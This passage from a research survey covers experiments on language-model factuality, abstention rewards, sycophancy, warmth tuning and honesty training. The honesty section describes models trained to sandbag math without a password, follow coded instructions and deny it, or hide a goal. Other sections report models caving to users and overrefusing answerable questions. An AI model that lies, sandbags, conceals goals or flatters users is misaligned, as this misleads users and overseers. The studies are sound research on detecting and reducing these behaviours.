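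Other experiments from the same year support this explanation. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied it directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). According to the summary in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), their study found that training on new facts can increase false answers linearly, because the model learns to answer confidently when it is uncertain. Kang and colleagues argued in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions copy the training replies to unfamiliar examples. The model will therefore invent specific details if those training replies are specific and confident, but will tend to say "I don't know" if they say that instead.

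Lin and colleagues applied the lesson to general instruction tuning, starting from the base model Llama-2 70B. The usual process was SFT on 3,200 instructions with replies written by people, followed by DPO on the model's own ratings of its replies. In the factuality-oriented version, they identified the instructions that called for facts and replaced their human-written replies with ones the base model had produced from a few examples, so that SFT would not introduce unfamiliar facts. They also added DPO pairs ranked by a separate factuality score. This model scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than the one from the usual process. On general instructions, a judge preferred its replies 51.2% of the time, close to a tie.

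Lin and colleagues found that ordinary preference training often increased false claims, and they blame a reward that favours long, detailed replies. Both of their 70B models had SFT and DPO, so the difference in factuality came from the choice of replies and rewards, not from tuning itself.

### A case where factual fine-tuning halved accuracy

Ackermann and Emanuilov report a much larger drop in accuracy. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model, on 17,726 questions and answers about rivers in the United States. The original model answered 16.7% of the questions correctly, and the fine-tuned model answered 8.5% correctly. They interpret this as replicating Gekhman and colleagues' result.

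The experiment does not support that conclusion well. The researchers scored the original model on 7,839 questions and the fine-tuned one on 17,725, ran each condition once, and did no significance test. They also describe training on the entire dataset, which has only one more question than the set they used for testing, so the model seems to have failed on questions whose answers it had just been trained to give. Both versions scored below 20%, which the researchers give as the score for random guessing among five options. A fault in the training or the answer format is at least as likely to explain these results as the effect of new facts.

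They trained a second copy to abstain by replacing the incorrect answers in its training data with "I don't know". It answered 8.6% of all the questions correctly. Of its abstentions, 56.7% were appropriate (precision), and it abstained in 63.7% of the cases that called for abstention (recall). These figures do not show how many of the remaining 91.4% of replies were errors and how many were abstentions.

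The precision figure is also difficult to interpret because the paper's test counts an abstention as appropriate if a database of river facts does not support an answer. The training, by contrast, taught the model to abstain where it had been wrong. A model that abstained exactly when it lacked the answer would lose precision on every question that the database could answer. (The "licensing oracle" of the title is a separate program that checks claims against this database and blocks unsupported ones. With retrieval, it reached 89.1% accuracy and gave no false answers to questions that the database didn't support, but the test used the same database to decide which answers were unsupported.)

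### Rewards that separate errors from abstentions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the scoring rule more cleanly. They used reinforcement learning to train instruction-tuned models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and an error scored −1. In a comparison run, "I don't know" also scored −1, so admitting ignorance scored no better than an error. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG without retrieved documents, with abstentions calculated as the remainder after correct answers and errors.

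| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruction tuning | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, "I don't know" costs 1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, "I don't know" earns 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The two reinforcement-learning rows match the worked example in the theory of rewards. When the reward gave no advantage to abstaining, the model stopped abstaining and made more errors, while its accuracy rose by less than three points. This model would rank first on a leaderboard based only on accuracy. When abstaining earned a neutral reward, right answers fell by 1.4 points and wrong answers fell by 28.2 points.

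The model learns when to abstain through GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group average. Suppose a group of four contains two right answers, one error and one "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so "I don't know", which earns 0, is below average and becomes less likely. With one right answer and two errors, the average is −0.25 and "I don't know" becomes more likely. In general, abstaining becomes more likely whenever errors outnumber right answers in the group, so the threshold is 50% accuracy among the attempted answers.

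Terven and colleagues point out that if every reply in the group is an answer, a higher penalty for answering lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out when the replies are compared. The algorithm can therefore reinforce abstention only if the model already abstains sometimes, as the reward-tilting formula implies. Llama abstained on 15% of the CRAG questions before training, which was enough.

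Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning uses SFT instead. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and, where none was right, replaced the training answer with "I don't know". This slightly reduced errors on CRAG but also cut right answers by more than a third. On the math problems in GSM8K, the R-Tuning model declined to answer 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, although the original model had got 83% right. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right and declined 2.7% of the time. The R-Tuning and three-way-reward models had both trained with retrieved documents. Training a model to abstain can therefore make it decline questions it could easily answer, though the three-way reward largely avoided this.

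The three-way reward also worked on three other sets of factual questions not used in training. Without documents, Llama's right answers, averaged over all four sets, fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's right answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. It declined more than two-thirds of the questions. By contrast, the researchers' RLHF baseline reduced Llama's right answers to 20.7% and increased its wrong answers to 57.8%.

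Grading errors can disrupt this kind of training. Wei and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers. When they replaced it with a rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. A strict checker can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, which discourages the model from answering. Terven and colleagues found many such mistakes in their own exact-match grading. In an audit of 150 replies, 40 that had been marked wrong were correct. They deliberately selected replies of different kinds, so the overall rate of grading errors is unknown.

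### Losing and regaining the ability to decline

In most reinforcement learning on math problems, every problem has an answer and the model earns nothing for declining. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the side effects of this training on four models, two base (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned. They tested the models on problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a number needed for the solution, so declining was the only right response. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

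All four models declined to answer less often after the training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before the training and 8% after. The base model Qwen2.5-7B, once trained, declined only 1% of the impossible questions in each of the three test sets.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. After this training, the base model Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on ordinary problems fell by 0 to 8 percentage points, depending on the test, but the paper does not report how much of the drop came from errors and how much from needless refusals. The training had little effect on the smaller base model until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

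The two instruction-tuned models took fewer training steps to learn to abstain. They often reached a high abstention rate within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150, even though all the models started from similarly low rates. General instruction tuning may make abstention easier to teach, but four models of different families and sizes are too few to establish this.

Training on math also changed the models' answers to factual questions, and Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. On SelfAware, a set of questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B declined 1% of questions before the training and 94% after. However, the experiment has no matching set of answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. Recognizing that a problem lacks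 a number is also a different skill from recognizing that one does not know someone's birthday, because noticing the missing number requires only a careful reading of the question.

### Four readings of a factuality gain

A model that makes fewer false statements after training may have learned new facts or may make better use of what it already learned. It may also make fewer claims in each reply, or require more confidence before it answers. Different measurements test these explanations, and more than one explanation can be true.

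| Reading | Measurement that tests it |
|---|---|
| New knowledge | Right answers to questions that the starting model missed in every one of many samples |
| Better use of old knowledge | How reliably the model ranks right answers above wrong ones, or how many it gets right at a fixed rate of abstention |
| Fewer claims per reply | True and false claims, counted separately |
| A higher threshold for answering | Right, wrong and declined answers under several penalties |

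New knowledge explains little of the gain in these experiments. Tian and colleagues tested their models on people who did not appear in the training data, so training is very unlikely to have taught the models facts about them. In Wei and colleagues' experiment without documents, the three-way reward slightly reduced the share of right answers. With retrieved documents, right answers on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, but the prompt supplied the facts and the model had learned to use them better. Wei and colleagues also drew 256 samples per question from the starting model to build training data for some of their comparison methods. A more direct test would be to count how many questions the trained model gets right among those the starting model missed in all 256 samples.

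Training can raise a model's FActScore by shortening its replies, without making the model more knowledgeable. If a biography goes from 20 true and 20 false claims to 10 true and 5 false, its score rises from 50% to 67%, but the reader gets half as many true claims. Shorter replies don't explain the result for the 7B model that Lin and colleagues trained on its own ranked biographies, because it made about 36 claims both before and after training. They also can't fully explain Tian and colleagues' best result, because the number of true claims rose. They may explain part of the 70B FLAME model's gain, because Lin and colleagues observed that it sometimes declined to answer or gave less detail when the subject was unfamiliar.

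The remaining two readings are harder to separate. A model with a higher threshold declines its least certain answers, so errors should fall faster than right answers if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. The Llama results on CRAG show this tendency. Without documents, training reduced the share of questions the model answered from 84.6% to 55.0%. If it had dropped answers at random, right answers would have fallen from 40.1% to about 26%. They fell only to 38.7%, so the answers it stopped giving were almost all wrong.

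Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for "I don't know" during training. These runs, which used retrieved documents, are the most direct evidence that the threshold for answering can move.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% chance of being right | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
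| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of errors and 1.1 points of right answers. Raising it further to 0.5 removed 3.6 points of errors and 6.1 points of right answers. About 63% of the answers lost in this second change were right, as we would expect if the model had stopped giving answers with a 50 to 75% chance of being correct. The figures are net changes between separate training runs, so the model may have changed its answers to many individual questions. Still, the pattern resembles a threshold moving across answers that the model can already rank by quality.

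A model's threshold for answering can also change without training. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026), instructions alone raised GPT-4o-mini's abstention rate from 42% to 82% on a 50-question test where most questions called for abstention.

Much of the information TruthRL used was available before training. When Wei and colleagues sampled several replies from the untrained Llama model and took a majority vote, larger samples gave more right answers, more abstentions and fewer errors. Tian and colleagues' consistency score worked on the same principle, and the model improved by learning to favour claims it already produced reliably. Training of this kind makes better use of old knowledge by bringing into a single reply information that one could otherwise obtain only by asking many times.

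### Training the answers or selecting among them

A researcher has to hold the answers fixed to find out whether training improves their ranking or only moves the threshold. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, an already tuned model, on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA. The original model produced one answer to each question, and the researchers used different methods to decide whether to show it. They also used reinforcement learning to train other copies of the model to answer or abstain directly.

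In the simplest method, the researchers asked the original model whether its answer was true and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". They calibrated this score on 500 other questions. For the learned selector, they trained a separate copy of the model on 8,000 candidate answers, labelled right or wrong, to predict whether an answer was correct. Each method had to reach 65% confidence in one test and 85% in the other. Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives the following split, averaged over both tests.

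| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the required confidence | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| Best-scoring of four reinforcement-learning variants | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% |
| Original model's own score, calibrated | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
| Learned selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The selector showed as many wrong answers as the calibrated score but nearly 11 points more right ones. Since both methods judged the same answers, the selector must have ranked them better. The researchers confirmed this with ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It rose from 0.779 to 0.852. When they used the 8,000 labels only to rescale the original score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, the gain disappeared.

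The labels therefore helped the selector use features of the questions and answers that the original score did not capture. The experiment does not show whether the selector used knowledge already in the model or learned from the labels which kinds of questions are difficult.

The reinforcement-learning results were less clear. The four variants ranked differently between training runs, and three runs of each were too few to settle which was best. The required confidence also had little effect on the trained models. In the variant trained under several requirements, raising the requirement from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only 2 percentage points, whereas the selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%. The trained model had become more cautious overall but had not learned to adjust its caution to the stated penalty for an error.

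Neither approach transferred well to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. The selector still ranked answers better than the original score did, but 43% of the few answers it showed were wrong, and it scored slightly below a system that never answers. Exact matching accounts for some of these errors, but the selector's estimated score remained below zero even after the partial audit. The three-way reward in TruthRL transferred better, but TruthRL used different starting models and a different grader, so these experiments cannot establish which method is better.

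### The missing tests of pressure and rewording

None of the main experiments by Wei, Shi, Terven or Ackermann and their colleagues tests whether the trained model keeps a correct answer when a user suggests a false one or rewords the question. Tian and colleagues also base their headline results on plain requests, for biographies and medical information, as do Lin and colleagues, for biographies and general tasks. These experiments therefore show gains on plain questions but leave the adherence half of truth tracking untested.

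TruthRL comes closest to such a test with comparison questions, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", whose prompts contain a wrong answer. Training raised Llama's share of right answers on these questions from 49.5% to 68.9% and reduced its share of wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5%. But the prompts only list the wrong answer as an option, so a model could do well on them and still give in to a user who insists that the wrong answer is right.

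Factuality tuning could make a model more or less likely to give in under pressure. De Marez and colleagues' account implies that a model gives up weakly held answers most easily, and a factuality-tuned model declines to give many of those in the first place. But training on plain questions never rewards the model for resisting a false suggestion. The model may also learn to treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty and retreat from a correct answer to "I don't know".

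The usual flip rate would not count such a retreat. A fair test would record right, wrong and declined answers before and after the suggestion, and would compare the models on the same questions. Without documents, the TruthRL version of Llama answered 55% of the CRAG questions and the original answered 85%. A flip rate computed on each model's own correct answers could therefore favour the trained model merely because it had declined the questions on which it was easiest to sway.

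## Training experiments: agreement, warmth and honesty

Some researchers train a model on a single trait, such as resisting a user's opinion, sounding warm or admitting deception, and then measure how its factual behaviour changes. Released models differ in many ways, so comparing them rarely shows which part of the training caused a difference. When a researcher trains one trait and compares the result with the original model, the new training is the likely cause of any difference. Most of these experiments, like most of the later ones on factuality, began with instruction-tuned models.

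### Training a model to keep its answers

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. The lead author is not the Wei who led TruthRL. They found that in Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, both larger size and instruction tuning increased agreement with users on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones. When they tested false addition statements, the models could identify the sums as wrong but still agreed with them if the user did.

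To reduce models' tendency to agree with users, Wei and colleagues added invented user opinions to public language tasks, so that the truth of a claim was independent of what the user thought of it. A model cannot do well on such examples by copying the user. But it also learns that users' opinions carry no information, which is often false of real opinions, since a user who corrects a model may know the answer.

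Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, tested how models respond when a user doubts an answer without suggesting another. They asked a question, replied to the answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and then asked for a final answer. Llama-2-13B Chat admitted a mistake after 99.9% of its correct answers and abandoned 81% of them.

The researchers looked for the parts of the model that caused this by testing its attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another. They replaced each head's output in turn with the output it gave when the user agreed, and measured how much less likely an apology became. Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. In "pinpoint tuning", the researchers trained only these heads. Some training examples required the model to defend a correct answer, and others required it to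 retract a wrong one.

Pinpoint tuning kept general ability much better than training all the weights on the same examples. Llama-2-13B's accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 34% to 25% after full training but was 35% after pinpoint tuning. Mistral-7B's score on the yes/no questions in StrategyQA fell from 66% to 8% after full training. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.

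Chen and colleagues also varied the number of heads they trained in Llama-2-13B. They report accuracy before and after the challenge, and the share of correct answers the model kept. We can calculate how many wrong answers it corrected from these figures, assuming the averages pool all the questions.

| Heads trained | Right answers kept | Wrong answers put right | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
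|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 41% | 49.0% | 30.3% |
| 8 | 38% | 36% | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 69% | 21% | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| 32 | 77% | 16% | 48.2% | 45.4% |
| 64 | 87% | 13% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

The training made the model much more accurate after a challenge and its first answers only slightly less accurate. But the model also corrected far fewer of its own errors. Some of its original 41% correction rate was luck, since a model that abandons most of its answers will sometimes switch to the right one. Still, the tuned model mostly learned to keep its answers, even though many training examples required it to change them. With 64 heads trained, a challenge barely changed its overall accuracy.

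### How far should a model move?

A standard for agreement has to say how much a user's opinion is worth. Bayes' rule gives one, using odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer to a true/false question, and a user who is right on 80% of such questions disagrees. If the user and the model make their mistakes independently, the user is four times as likely to disagree when the model is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the model is right therefore fall from 9:1 to 9:4, or about 69%, so it should keep its answer but with less confidence. If it had started at 60%, the same disagreement would lower its confidence to about 27%, and it should switch. Some switches away from a correct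 answer are therefore reasonable given the information available to the model.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025, later revised) applied Bayes' rule to questions with uncertain answers. Models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The researchers asked each model for its initial probability that a claim was true, the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim was true and if it was false, and its final probability for the claim. They compared this final probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's other answers.

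Each of six models gave the final probability with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third person, and with the same opinion stated by the user. The third person is a control, because anyone's opinion may be evidence but there is no obvious reason to give the user's more weight than a stranger's. The user's opinion had more effect in all six models. The extra shift multiplied the odds by about 1.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by about 3.2 in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model.

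Agreeing with the user generally moved a model further from the Bayesian answer when it had already overreacted to the evidence, but usually moved it closer when it had underreacted, though for the wrong reason. However, the Bayesian answer is based only on the original evidence and gives the user's opinion no weight, so this measure cannot show when a model's response to a well-informed user was justified.

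Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B to follow Bayes' rule. BayesSFT trained the model to imitate the 600 of its own estimates that best fitted the rule, while BayesDPO trained it to prefer whichever of two estimates was closer to the rule. Both methods significantly reduced the departure from Bayes' rule, but they affected agreement differently. BayesSFT moved much of the model's deference from the user to other people. It cut the extra shift towards the user from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds, but the shift towards a third person grew from about zero to 0.66. When the researchers averaged five estimates per question, the total shift towards the user's view rose from 0.51 to 0.77 after BayesSFT and fell to 0.34 after BayesDPO.

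These results concern consistency rather than accuracy. A model that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can still be wrong if it starts from a false belief, and the moral questions had no agreed answers to check against. BayesSFT also used the same training target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion, so, like the synthetic data of 2023, it trained the model to ignore opinions rather than judge which ones deserve weight.

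### A reward for surprisingly common answers

Most training against sycophancy requires the correct answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to do without them by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that economists designed for surveys. The model writes 64 replies to a true/false question that comes with a user's opinion. Each reply gives an answer and predicts the percentage of people who would answer "true". The reward has two parts:

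- an information score, ln(actual share of replies giving this answer ÷ predicted share);
- a prediction score, which is higher when the reply's prediction is closer to the actual shares.

For example, suppose every reply predicts that 40% will say "false", but 60% do. The "false" replies get an information score of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and the "true" replies get −0.41. An answer gains nothing from being popular if the replies predicted its popularity, so copying the user brings no advantage when the replies predict how many of them will copy. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in very large groups and under strong assumptions, a reply that copies the user scores lower on average than an honest one, but they do not prove that training will therefore reduce copying. The reward also doesn't depend on whether an answer is factually correct, so if all the replies share a misconception and predict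 that they will, the reward does not push the model to change.

The researchers tested the method on SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and retested older methods on the same questions. The flip rate, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion, started at about 23%.

| Training | Uses correct answers | Flip rate afterwards | Change in accuracy with the opinion | Change in accuracy without it |
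|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 4% | +13 points | −2 points |
| Synthetic data | Yes | 1% | +22 points | +1 point |
| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | 3% | +19 points | +2 points |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | Yes | 5% | +17 points | 0 points |

The test had only 100 questions and the researchers trained each version once, so the small differences mean little. None of these methods changed accuracy on plain questions much. The Truth Serum needed no answer key, but it used about 80 times as much computing power as the synthetic data method, which did slightly better.

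The benefit did not carry over well when the researchers trained four other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. On the same kind of test, the flip rate rose slightly in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by 9 points in Phi-3-mini, but the researchers had chosen that version by hand after the automatic rule selected one that gave the same answer with and without the opinion. In five-turn conversations, all five models held their position longer on average, and the improvement was significant in three.

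When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction score from the reward, SmolLM3 converged on a single answer. Under the prompt used in training, its flip rate fell sharply, but its accuracy on validation questions fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Because the flip rate counts changes in both directions, we cannot tell from the results whether the trained models still accepted valid corrections.

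### Warmth

Developers often train models to sound friendly, which in principle changes only the style of an answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether it also changes the content. The final version of their study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then used SFT to train Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

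The warm models made more errors on all four tests that the researchers used:

| Test | Subject | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 4.9 points |

The average increase was 7.4 points, from original error rates of 4 to 35%. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the averages for plain questions.)

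Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The researchers say the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. They tested only false beliefs, so their results don't rule out that warm models also accept more valid corrections.

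Agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because the warm models also made more errors when the user had expressed no opinion. The researchers used several controls to look for other causes:

- General ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GSM8K hardly changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
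- Length. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but after adjusting for length the error rate was still 7.0 points higher.
- Fine-tuning as such. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, errors ranged from 3 points more than the original's to 13 points fewer.
- Training method. Telling the original models to be warm, without training them, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

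The cold models are the most informative control because they show that fine-tuning on these conversations is not enough on its own to cause the effect. They don't completely isolate warmth, since the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, such as how many qualifications they kept. The researchers compared only a sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. The stable MMLU scores suggest that the larger models retained the knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

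SFT alone caused this, without any reward for agreement. But the starting models had already gone through their developers' training, and may have learned to associate a warm tone with agreement during it.

### Honesty

A model may give a false answer even when it represents the correct one. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and test ways to prevent lying. Honesty in this sense differs from accuracy, because an honest model can still be wrong about anything it has learned incorrectly.

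They used five settings in which Claude models often lied:

- the user's question implied a harmful purpose, and the model picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question;
- a role in the prompt, such as campaign worker, put pressure on the model to misstate a fact;
- the researchers had trained the model to do badly at math unless the prompt contained a password;
- they had trained it to follow coded instructions and deny doing so;
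- they had trained it to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it.

To check that a wrong answer was a lie, the researchers looked for evidence that the model knew the correct answer. In the multiple-choice setting, for instance, the model had to answer the neutral version of the question correctly at least 75% of the time.

The best training method was supervised fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. In these examples, a prompt told the model to deceive people, and the model either admitted this when asked or confessed to an earlier lie. None of the examples came from the five settings. This training raised the average share of honest replies from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when combined with a prompt that encouraged honesty. Extra training on code, instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the models had not simply forgotten how to lie.

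The combined method reached about 80% or more in the settings with coded instructions, harmful questions and role pressure. In the password setting, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. It made the least progress in the hidden-goal setting, where honesty training alone reached 36%.

The training contained no answers to the test questions, so better answers to the math and multiple-choice questions must have come from knowledge the models already had. But the settings are artificial, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary questions, where most false answers may be honest mistakes. Three of the models were trained specifically to lie or conceal something, and in the multiple-choice setting the researchers forced the model to start its reply with an opening bracket because it otherwise often refused. The password setting is also ambiguous, because the locked model,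 when made to write the user's next message, conceded errors in 77% of its wrong solutions but also in 40% of its correct ones.

Confession can also conflict with resistance to pressure. Llama-2-13B Chat admitted a mistake after nearly all of its correct answers, so it would do very well on a test that rewarded only confession. The honesty examples always contained something to confess, while Chen and colleagues' examples included correct answers to defend. When Wang and colleagues used their models to look for lies in Claude's replies to everyday requests, most of the models flagged only about 5% of the replies. This is some evidence against a general habit of false confession, but judging a quoted reply is different from answering a sceptical user.

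### Transfer between trained traits

Training a model on one trait can change others, and not always for the worse. Warmth training increased factual errors and agreement with users, while cold training left accuracy about the same or improved it. After honesty training, models gave correct answers that they had previously withheld. Training against agreement improved accuracy under pressure but had little effect on plain questions, as we would expect if it changed how the model uses the user's opinion without adding knowledge.

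Resistance to pressure transferred only weakly to new kinds of questions. Chen and colleagues' tuned Llama-2-13B had learned to keep most of its correct answers to factual questions, but on opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research it still matched the user's view 81% of the time, compared with 83% before training. In Mytsyk and colleagues' retest, even a new prompt on the same subject undid the effect of pinpoint tuning. When the prompt also asked the model to predict other people's answers, accuracy fell by 12 points if the prompt included the user's opinion and by 15 points if it didn't.

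Wang and colleagues trained models to be honest only in a special mode that a marker in the prompt switched on. The models also became more honest outside this mode, though they still sometimes lied within it. Several attempts to separate the two modes more sharply failed.

In the prompt experiments, instructing Qwen-32B to be warm increased its errors by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief, even though its weights had not changed. This suggests that the model had already linked a warm manner with accepting what people say, and that fine-tuning strengthened the link. If so, the effect of a trait depends partly on what accompanies it in the training text, which would help explain why traits change together. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but it is not yet known whether this would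 preserve both warmth and accuracy.

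## Base and tuned versions compared on plain questions

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of the training at a time, usually in a model that was already tuned. Other researchers compare base models with the versions developers released after general instruction or preference training, using plain questions that don't include a user's opinion.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared 32 models on five tasks. Ten models came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by a large group of scientists. All of them came out between 2020 and 2023, so the results describe early generations of models.

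| Task | What the model has to do | What makes a question harder | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | More carrying | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | More letters | 1,570 |
| Cities | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | Less well-known cities | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's own ratings | 1,544 |
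| Text changes | Reformat, edit or extract information | Longer texts and more changes | 730 |

The city and science questions mainly test knowledge of the world, while the other tasks test how well a model handles digits, letters and text.

The researchers gave each model every question in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and the internet. To put the five tasks on one scale, they asked people how likely an average person was to fail, and converted the answers into a difficulty score from 0 to 100. For example, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling a seven-letter word scores 50.

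Automatic rules then sorted about 4.2 million replies into right, wrong and "avoidant". An avoidant reply is any text that doesn't answer the question, such as a refusal, an admission of ignorance or an off-topic continuation.

### Fewer avoided questions, more wrong answers

The tuned models gave more right answers than the base models but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. In the GPT series, avoidance fell sharply between GPT-3 ada, the smallest base model, and the tuned model text-davinci-003, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA series changed less, but in the same direction.

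Zhou and colleagues summarize the change with the share of failures that are wrong answers:

wrong ÷ (wrong + avoided)

They call a high share "ultracrepidarian", an old word for people who give opinions on matters they know nothing about. The share rose greatly, but it leaves out the right answers. An invented example with 100 questions shows why this matters:

| Model | Right | Avoided | Wrong | Failures that are wrong answers | Selective risk |
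|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 40 | 30 | 43% | 50% |
| Tuned | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 47% |

The tuned model in the example does much worse on the researchers' measure, but its selective risk (the share of attempted answers that are wrong) is slightly lower. If a right answer earns one point, an avoided question earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points, the tuned model scores higher when c is below about 1.3. Whether the tuned model is "less reliable", the phrase used in the paper's title, therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

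### Separating size from tuning

The GPT series cannot show whether size or tuning caused the change. The smallest base model has 350 million parameters, and the tuned models are much larger and newer. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4. A filter also moderated the output of the last three GPT models.

The better evidence comes from nine matched pairs of base and tuned models, in which both models have the same size and pretraining. Three are LLaMA-2 models and their chat versions, and six are BLOOM models and their tuned versions, called BLOOMz. Zhou and colleagues plotted results for the LLaMA, BLOOM and untuned GPT models against the computation used in training. The tuned models avoided answering much less often than the base models and gave many more wrong answers.

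Among the base models alone, larger ones gave more right answers but also considerably more wrong ones. Both scaling and tuning therefore led models to answer questions they would otherwise have avoided, sometimes correctly.

Supervised tuning appears to be enough to produce this pattern, even without preference training. LLaMA-2-chat went through RLHF and safety training, but BLOOMz had only supervised training on a mixture of tasks, which added at most 2.4% to the training text. The researchers report the same pattern in both families. This fits the TruthRL experiment, in which SFT on correct answers removed abstention completely. One of the six BLOOM pairs is less well matched, because the researchers compressed the largest BLOOMz model to fit it on their machines.

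### Is off-topic text a form of caution?

A critic can object that the base models were never cautious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these models tended to produce text that nobody could interpret as an answer. A base model that follows an exam question with another exam question is continuing the document, as it was trained to do, not judging that it lacks the answer. On this view, tuning taught the models to treat a question as a request, which exposed errors that the off-topic text had hidden.

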